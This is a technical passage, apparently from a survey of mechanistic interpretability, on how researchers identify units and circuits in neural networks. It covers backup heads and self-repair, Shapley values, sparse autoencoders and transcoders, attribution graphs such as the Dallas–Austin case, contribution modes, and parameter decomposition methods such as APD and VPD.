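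To use conditional co-ablation, a researcher must supply S. The evidence for the method is also weaker beyond this circuit. In 12 further tests on sets of heads with known roles, its scores agreed in direction with directly measured repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes a way to detect such relations without a known starting set. The method classifies each edge leading into a component as part of an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER, which sums its inputs. Noising and denoising miss different gates, so a researcher can run both searches and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

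Removing edges from GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task confirmed the gate labels. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, and for ADDERs the second removal added to the damage. The inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups. However, the labels depend on where each search stops. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, ADDER edges are mislabeled as AND or OR edges, so the researchers kept the two circuits about equal in size.

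### Averaging over subsets

Another approach is to average a component's effect over many combinations of the others. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, adds the components one at a time and records how much each one contributes when it joins:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of components that came before i, and v is the performance with only the components in brackets active. Take an OR gate with inputs A and B. Whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2 instead of the zero it gets from single removals.

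*Compositional RL* (2026) applies the Shapley value to groups of cooperating language models and lists the four requirements that only this value satisfies. One is that interchangeable members receive equal credit, which is a drawback for identifying which component normally produces the output. If B is inactive whenever A is present but replaces it perfectly when A is removed, each subset performs as it does in the OR gate, so A and B still get 1/2 each.

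Computing the value exactly requires testing every subset of components, and n components have 2ⁿ subsets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) does this for the query, key and value inputs of an attention head, which takes only eight combinations. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the indirect-object circuit and reports mostly redundancy between heads with the same role. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing only pairs would take about 10,000 runs per prompt but could miss a backup that responds only when all three name movers are removed.

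Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values by sampling. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) did this for the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, using an algorithm that concentrates on finding the highest values. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters effectively destroyed the network's accuracy. These filters matter as a group, but the result doesn't show that each one carries out a separate step.

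### Searching for sets

*Slaying the Hydra*, published in October 2026, combines a search over sets of components with a way to stop backups from responding. It borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, but if we hold fixed that his rock never hits, the bottle breaks only if she throws. The researchers similarly hold some later components at their normal values while they patch earlier ones. With ordinary noising, the backup name movers scored 0.74 as a group and the name movers only 0.14. When the researchers averaged over different choices of components to hold fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

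The search algorithm, JuntaLearner, gives each head an adjustable score. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws several sets of heads, favouring those with high scores.
2. It patches all the heads in a set together, optionally holds some later heads fixed, and measures how much performance the model loses.
3. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent to favour the more damaging sets.

The sets start large, to catch effects that appear only when several heads fail together, and shrink as training proceeds.

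The table compares JuntaLearner with exact patching of one head at a time. It covers up to five tasks in each of three models, 15 combinations in all. Each figure is an average that gives extra weight to small circuits, and higher is better. The last column subtracts the damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks.

| Method | Damage when removed | Faithfulness | Damage specific to the task |
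|---|---|---|---|
| One head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With one setting per model, the gain over single-head patching is negligible. The last row probably overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the settings that scored best on each measure. JuntaLearner's advantage over gradient estimates was larger. On the slowest task in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. Holding all later heads fixed during training lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama, although it had corrected the order of the name movers and backups.

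These small gains fit Rushing and Nanda's argument that a few components matter far more than the rest, so a component can still rank near the top even if self-repair removes much of its measured effect. Compensation may therefore distort the scores badly while changing only some decisions about which heads belong in a circuit.

### Hidden units or a shared function

These results can be read as showing that the network has definite units and redundancy merely hides them. The name movers are the best evidence for this reading. In the intact model they write the correct name to the output, just as Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and having a substitute doesn't change that. Conditional co-ablation can find the substitutes, but only when the researcher removes the right heads.

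The other reading is that the function never belonged to particular heads. Rushing and Nanda observed that backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text, with nothing removed. On the indirect-object task, the backups also began to copy names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers may work on the same next-token prediction, so that the first capable head performs the function and signals that it is done. They also note that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have substitutes, which is evidence against this as a general account.

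Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that even the sign of a group of heads' contribution can depend on which other heads are active. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

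The two readings are partly about different questions. Direct effects can show that the name movers did most of the copying on a normal run, but only joint tests reveal that the model's ability to copy the name depends on a larger group. The case for fixed units is much weaker for the neurons that compensate through anti-erasure, because different neurons respond on different prompts. Even for the heads, joint tests can't determine whether several heads that can all copy names are separate units or copies of one unit, because both descriptions predict the same output for every combination of removals.

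## Learned features and attribution graphs

The interventions described so far mostly act on parts of the architecture, such as heads, MLPs and neurons. If superposition is common, each part's score mixes the effects of many features, and intervening on the same part more carefully would not separate them.

Influence scores change with the choice of axes, so they can't identify better parts on their own. The candidates have to be chosen by another criterion, usually sparsity. Most properties are absent from most inputs (few sentences mention Texas), so a good set of directions should describe each activation with only a few of them. Sparsity is measured without using the model's answer, so if the chosen directions turn out to have specific, predictable effects on the answer, the selection didn't guarantee those effects. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, trains directions to have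 them. This difference is the best argument for learning the units from activations first and testing their influence afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ keeps the entries of f from being negative. Each entry is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

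‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and S penalises having many features active at once. The researcher chooses λ and the number of features, called the dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

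In the earlier example of superposition, a network stored two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. An autoencoder can learn f₁ = ReLU(h) and f₂ = ReLU(−h), at most one of which is active at a time, and reconstruct h as f₁ − f₂. Setting f₁ to zero then removes the first feature when it is present and changes nothing when only the second is present. The autoencoder still can't recover the two features when both are present.

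Marks and colleagues (2024) built circuits from autoencoder features instead of heads or neurons and applied the method to subject–verb agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, credit them with estimating each feature's effect by a linear approximation while blocking gradients through the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Because this error stays in the network as a separate term, rewriting an activation in terms of features doesn't change the output.

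An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network, but not the step that produced it. With one autoencoder before an MLP and another after it, a feature on the first side can affect one on the second through thousands of neurons. A transcoder replaces that step. It reads the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λS(a). The nonlinear step now acts within single features, so the direct effect of one feature on a later one depends only on how well the first feature's output direction matches the second's input direction.

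Some evidence suggests that transcoders find better features than autoencoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a network whose true features are known. The directions that the transcoder's features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. The paper attributes this gap to the autoencoder receiving its target as its input, which lets it reconstruct the target from convenient directions that play no part in the computation.

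### Tracing a circuit through a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) combined transcoders with attribution to map the computation behind a single answer. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

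a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The largest version for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent.

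A replacement model uses the reconstructions in place of the MLPs. The research model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, a replacement that has a different top prediction half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

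A local replacement model is built for each prompt. It freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original model's run, and adds an error term to each MLP output equal to what the transcoder missed. By construction, it reproduces every activation and logit on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

Freezing these parts leaves the features' own thresholds as the only nonlinear steps, so attribution between features becomes exact. The result is a graph whose nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

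A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} adds up all the linear routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.5 from an error term. Its input is 3, and the graph accounts for all of it, although nobody can say what the error term stands for.

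Even exact edges don't show whether a feature needs all of its inputs (AND) or only one of them (OR). Suppose features A and B each contribute 1 to a third feature, C, so that C's input is 2. If C's threshold is 1.5, removing either A or B switches C off, but if the threshold is 0.5, C stays active at half strength. The edges are the same in both cases, so a researcher has to check the threshold or intervene to tell which one applies.

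Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Multiplying along a path gives the strength of that path, and the sum over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A is the matrix of scaled edges. If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40 per cent of the input to the logit for "Austin", this path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.2. Because of the absolute values, a feature whose positive and negative effects cancel can still rank highly. Pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

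Researchers then label the remaining features by reading text on which they are active, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". On a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different capitalizations and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered to the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one. The boxes in the final diagram are therefore groups of learned features that a person chose for that prompt.

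The last step is to test the graph in the original model by changing the activations of a group of features and checking whether other features and the output respond as predicted.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to investigate whether Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by reasoning in two steps or by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

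In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted "say Austin" features. Features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which also promoted "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before running any interventions. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

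The swap is strong evidence about what the features represent, because it produced the particular new answer predicted rather than just a worse one. It supports the claim that these groups of features carry the state's identity and that later steps use it. But other sets of features could pass the same test, including sets that divide "Texas" into different parts.

Predictions about arithmetic were less exact. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit but gave the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These results supported the separation between the two paths better than the precise account of how the model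 computed the last digit.

The interventions also have weaknesses as tests. Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs fixed at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects within that range automatically agree with the graph. Only later effects, including the effect on the answer, can contradict it. They typically tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism. However, extreme values can also put the network into states it never normally enters.

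Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. The Dallas result therefore shows that the method can recover an intermediate step, but not how often it does.

### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on prompts they hadn't chosen for being interesting. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in the features downstream. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. A feature's influence over all paths also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge or its activation did.

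In a harder test, researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects layer by layer. After one layer, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The responses diverged further in later layers, especially in size, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. A graph is therefore more reliable for one step than for a long chain of steps, although researchers usually want to explain a chain.

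Agreement between the full replacement model and the original varies with the model and the prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 per cent agreement for GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but measured this on the study's own task prompts. In *DifFRACT* (2026), replacing all 32 MLPs of an image generator preserved the composition of its pictures but lost fine detail. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still gives about 50 per cent as the general figure for language models.

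The graphs omit some computations entirely. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because that name followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", not how the head located it. Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph didn't show how it had identified the correct option.

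Error terms can be just as damaging. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace what had led to the refusal. The graphs also include only active features, so they omit features that matter because they have been suppressed. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

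### Choosing units by contribution

Autoencoders learn features that reconstruct activity well, and researchers examine those features' effect on the output only afterwards. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead learn units from the contributions that neurons make to the output.

The difference between activation and contribution matters when an active neuron lowers the score of the chosen class. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 5, but raising the first by 1 raises that score by 1, while raising the second by 1 lowers it by 1. Their contributions are 5 and −5. An autoencoder trained on activations could group them together despite their opposite effects.

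Melander and colleagues applied the method mainly to ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its neurons form channels, each of which looks for the same pattern at every location in the image. For each of 50,000 images, they proceeded as follows:

1. They used integrated gradients with ten steps to estimate each neuron's contribution to the score of the top class.
2. They added up the contributions within each channel and kept the positive totals.

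They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting table of channels and images. Each direction it learned, called a mode, is a set of channels that tend to contribute together.

In the middle layers, modes learned from contributions matched image classes better than modes learned from activations, although learning the modes used no class labels. For the class "black widow", removing the 2 per cent of channels that ranked highest in the two best-matching contribution modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels produced a network that could recognise that class and little else. Across classes, Melander and colleagues could disable a class by removing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation. Contributions also outperformed activations in a vision transformer, but ablation worked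 less well there overall.

The method should have some advantage on this test, because it selects channels by their effect on class scores and the test measures their effect on class accuracy. The results are good evidence that these channels matter together for a class, but they don't show that a mode carries out one step, since channels that do different things for the same class would also contribute together.

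### Different dictionaries, different features

If learned features were a network's real units, every good dictionary should contain the same ones. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. They tested whether learned features are canonical by moving them between autoencoders of different sizes, a method they call stitching.

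Leask and colleagues compared each feature in the larger dictionary with the most similar direction in the smaller one. In GPT-2 small, adding features with no close match (a cosine similarity below 0.7) to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Adding features with a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the autoencoder then represented the same thing twice. By replacing features in the smaller dictionary with their close matches from the larger one, and adding the features that had no match, they moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288 while the reconstruction improved on average.

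A larger dictionary is more complete, but its features are not necessarily more basic. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, so it needs only one active feature to describe the same square. The sparsity penalty therefore favours "blue square", even if the network treats colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in real models by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. One feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

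Influence on the output can't always decide between such dictionaries. Let b be the direction for blue and s the direction for square. The small dictionary represents b + s with two features, while the large one has a single feature with the direction b + s. Deleting both small features removes the same vector as deleting the large one, so the output changes in the same way. But if deleting b alone makes the network get the colour wrong and the shape right, the network can use the two properties separately. That still doesn't show that "blue" is atomic, because it might split further.

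Ameisen and colleagues met the same problem in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. They respond that interpretable concepts exist at several levels of detail, so researchers need different levels for different questions, and future methods should learn a hierarchy. Leask and colleagues also recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. This is a good defence of learned features as tools, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the claim that a dictionary lists the network's units.

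Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, changing only the random starting weights. In a dictionary of about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and these accounted for 13.7 per cent of feature activity. Of the 32,000 features in a smaller dictionary, 9,800 had a match, and these accounted for 29.6 per cent. Many of the matched features corresponded to single neurons in the original MLP.

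Melander and colleagues found nearly identical results from different random starts, which may make contribution modes look more stable. However, they added together all the modes that matched a class before comparing the results, and this sum could stay the same while its division into modes changed. Larger dictionaries did produce more modes per class without much change in the sum.

### Features in random networks

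The argument from sparsity assumes that sparse, readable features reflect what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights.

Heap and colleagues scored readability with a language model, which described when each feature was active and then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages had activated the feature. For the largest model, features from the trained and random versions had similar scores. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower. Scores fell to near chance when the trained model received random noise instead of consistent token embeddings, so the test could detect the absence of structure.

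Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure and that a random network may preserve it. If so, an autoencoder could correctly identify what a random network's activations contain, even though the network never learned anything.

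Like a successful probe, a readable feature is therefore poor evidence of a learned step. The objection is weaker for features that have also passed an intervention test. A random network has no association between California and Sacramento that a swap could use, so the structure of text alone can't explain the Dallas result. But Lindsey and colleagues tested only a few groups of features this way, out of a dictionary of 30 million.

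### When the replacement works differently

Another objection to attribution graphs is that they describe the replacement model rather than the original network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. If the only test of a replacement is whether its outputs match the original's, the test cannot distinguish between different mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

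Suppose an MLP computes x₁ + x₂, and the two inputs are always equal in the training data. A transcoder that computes 2x₁ has no error on that data, and a graph built from it would show no contribution from x₂. But changing x₂ alone would change the MLP's output and not the transcoder's.

Ameisen and colleagues accept that low error doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. They hope to make mismatched mechanisms less likely by training on varied text and requiring a match at every layer instead of only at the output, and they rely on interventions in the original model to catch the mismatches that remain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a further remedy, penalising differences between the derivatives of the transcoder and those of the MLP. In the example, the MLP's derivatives are (1, 1) and the transcoder's are (2, 0), so the penalty would be nonzero even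 though the outputs agree.

The derivatives of existing transcoders can differ greatly from those of the MLPs they approximate. Shabalin and Piotrowski found an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two in one layer of Gemma, compared with 0.71 in the example. This is direct evidence that a transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs without responding to changes in the input in the same way. But derivatives only describe the effects of small changes, so the result doesn't show that larger interventions would fail.

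Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared a cross-layer transcoder with a mechanism that researchers had already studied by hand. In the Greater-Than task, certain neurons in GPT-2 small raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire built an attribution graph for a prompt about a war that began in 1711 and found relevant features without the original study's hand-designed experiments, but the resulting account was messier. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, and a third promoted even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which may explain why some were so narrow, and didn't intervene on the model to test which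 description fits it better.

A cross-layer transcoder can also identify the right concepts but misrepresent the steps between them. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the cross-layer graph left out an interaction that appeared in the layer-by-layer graph, where "Copenhagen" features also activated a "Denmark" feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. If this also occurs in the original model, a researcher could confirm by intervention that the "Copenhagen" features matter and still miscount the steps that lead to "Denmark".

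## Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition divides up the original weights, which avoids the mismatch between a transcoder and the MLP it replaces. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* starts from the premise that researchers are better at interpreting the information that flows through a network than the mechanisms that process it. The weights and nonlinear functions carry out the computation, and the activations are its results. So if a network has units of computation, it makes sense to look for them among pieces of the weights.

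Any combination of these pieces is a network with the original architecture, whereas a transcoder may compute functions that the MLP could not. The same method works for attention layers and MLPs. But there are infinitely many ways to write a set of weights as a sum, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Each piece should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any input. Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they form one piece. Removing that piece should change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

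The earlier network that stored two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂, shows how the rule works. Its weights, W = (1, −1), are the sum of (1, 0) and (0, −1). When only x₁ is active, removing all or part of the second piece doesn't change the output. W is also the sum of two copies of (½, −½), but the network would need both copies on every input. The rule therefore favours the first division, which has one piece per feature. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can't find this division because they never return more pieces than the rank of the matrix (its number of independent rows), which here is one.

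Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), learns the pieces by repeating three steps:

1. It uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output.
2. It runs the network with only the highest-scoring pieces and adjusts them so that the output matches the original.
3. It penalises active pieces that have a high rank or extend over more layers than necessary, and any difference between the sum of all the pieces and the original weights.

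Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In one that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, the pieces closely matched the features' directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.996) but were about 6 per cent too small. Another network approximated 100 functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a piece for each function, and removing half of the pieces usually made little difference if the relevant ones were kept. When the 50 neurons were split between two layers, APD found pieces that spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions.

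The first test is not fully independent of APD, because Braun and colleagues chose the 40 feature directions as the right answer partly for meeting the same three requirements that APD optimises. The test therefore shows that APD can find a division that meets them, but not that the requirements identify the right one.

APD also needed a lot of compute, because every piece was as large as the whole network, and it was sensitive to its settings, including the number of active pieces, which the researcher had to fix. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced SPD, which needs less compute because it divides each weight matrix into much smaller pieces. SPD trains a function to predict which pieces matter on each input, then tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. It worked on slightly larger and more complex models, but how to group the small pieces into complete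 mechanisms remained an open problem. In toy models, researchers could group the pieces because they already knew the mechanisms.

### Adversarial decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

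Each piece U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with V_c and outputs U_c scaled by the result. There can be more pieces than W has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ is W minus the sum of the pieces, so the pieces and Δ always add up to exactly W.

A second network predicts the causal importance of every piece at each token position, a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece has to stay intact. If g is 0, removing any part of it should leave the output unchanged. The remainder always has an importance of 0. To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each piece by

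m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0.3 can have any strength from 0.3 to 1. The model's predictions should stay about the same for every combination of values of r.

This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 2, so both have to count as important.

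The strict condition also excludes a trivial solution in which each training input has its own piece, invented to produce the right output on that input alone. These pieces have nothing to do with the network's mechanism, but each would give the right output on its input if all the others were removed. If only some of the others are removed, the rest interfere and the output is wrong.

Since nobody can test every combination, Bushnaq and colleagues use random values of r and also values that gradient ascent has chosen to do as much damage as possible. Training then minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

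- the change in the model's predictions with random values of r
- the change with adversarial values of r
- the total importance of all the pieces, Σ gᵖ, averaged over token positions
- an extra penalty on pieces that are important often, which multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + the piece's total over the batch)
- the size of the remainder.

The fourth discourages a rank-one piece from combining two mechanisms. If both write in the direction u, one reading from v₁ and the other from v₂, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one. Suppose each mechanism is needed on 100 tokens, but never both on the same token. The total importance is 200 whether they are separate or combined. The extra penalty is 200 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332 for separate pieces and 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530 for a combined one, so training favours separating them.

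### Using influence to define the units

With patching, a researcher chooses the units first and then scores their influence. In VPD, influence helps to define the units, because training keeps changing them until only a few influence the output on any given input.

This gives one answer to the problem of axes. The earlier output h₁ + h₂ has the weights (1, 1). If h₁ and h₂ are always active together, using the single piece (1, 1) incurs a smaller penalty than using both (1, 0) and (0, 1) on every input. If they are active on different inputs, the frequency penalty is lower for the two separate pieces. The same weights can therefore have one unit or two depending on the data, so the units are not a property of the weights alone. This is defensible, since two mechanisms that always run together can reasonably be counted as one.

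VPD's training selects for sparse pieces, with few important on any input, so their sparsity is poor evidence that they are real units. Tests that training did not optimise for would provide better evidence.

### A small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 weight matrices, excluding the embeddings. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token position.

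The important pieces account for only part of the model's performance. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. With all the pieces but not the remainder, the loss was 2.72. With only the pieces whose importance was above zero, it was 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training.

The requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination is also only partly met. A 20-step search for a damaging combination changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, but a 160-step search raised this to 25.3. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit slight noise from mechanisms that the model isn't really using. But they haven't settled how much robustness is enough. This is a serious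 gap, because the requirement separates real pieces from invented ones.

They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting them. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When both were trained with the same objective, VPD no longer did better overall, although it did do better when tested on an objective not used in training.

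The two methods differ more clearly in how they use extra capacity. VPD always used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces when the number available ranged from half to four times that of the main run. A piece counted as used if it was active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders used most of the extra features they were given. VPD's stable count weakens the objection that the number of units depends on the size of the dictionary, but it doesn't show that each run found the same pieces.

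### Mechanisms across several heads

In the model's second layer, one head attends mainly to the previous token, so a study of individual heads would probably label it a previous-token head. VPD instead found a single pair of pieces, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, that produces this behaviour in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had almost no effect on it.

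VPD's attention pieces can extend over all the heads in a layer, so finding some that do is weak evidence that the model itself spreads a mechanism across heads. But other pieces were concentrated in one or two heads, such as a query piece that responds to verbs like "is" when they follow "it" or "there". This makes it more likely that the spread of the previous-token mechanism reflects how the model works. The heads also seem to copy different information from the tokens they attend to, so they may share the step that selects the token and then carry out separate steps.

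### Six pieces or 150

VPD's strict condition can make a circuit much larger. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction. When they removed all the others, six pieces were enough, giving "her" a probability of 0.895. But when an adversary could restore any amount of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same attack.

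They argue that the same problem probably affects much circuit research, which usually tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it at once. Even without an adversary, the six pieces gave "her" a much higher probability than the full model did, so they must leave out parts of the computation that lower it. This result avoids the objection that an adversary creates combinations that never occur in normal operation. The larger circuit is also incomplete, because it raised the probability to 1.000 without the adversary.

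### Editing one piece by hand

Researchers can also use the pieces to edit the model, since each piece reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In the third layer's MLP, Bushnaq and colleagues found several pieces that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but had little or no activity on other colons. They changed the writing direction of one of these pieces to raise the logit of "o" and left its reading direction unchanged. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

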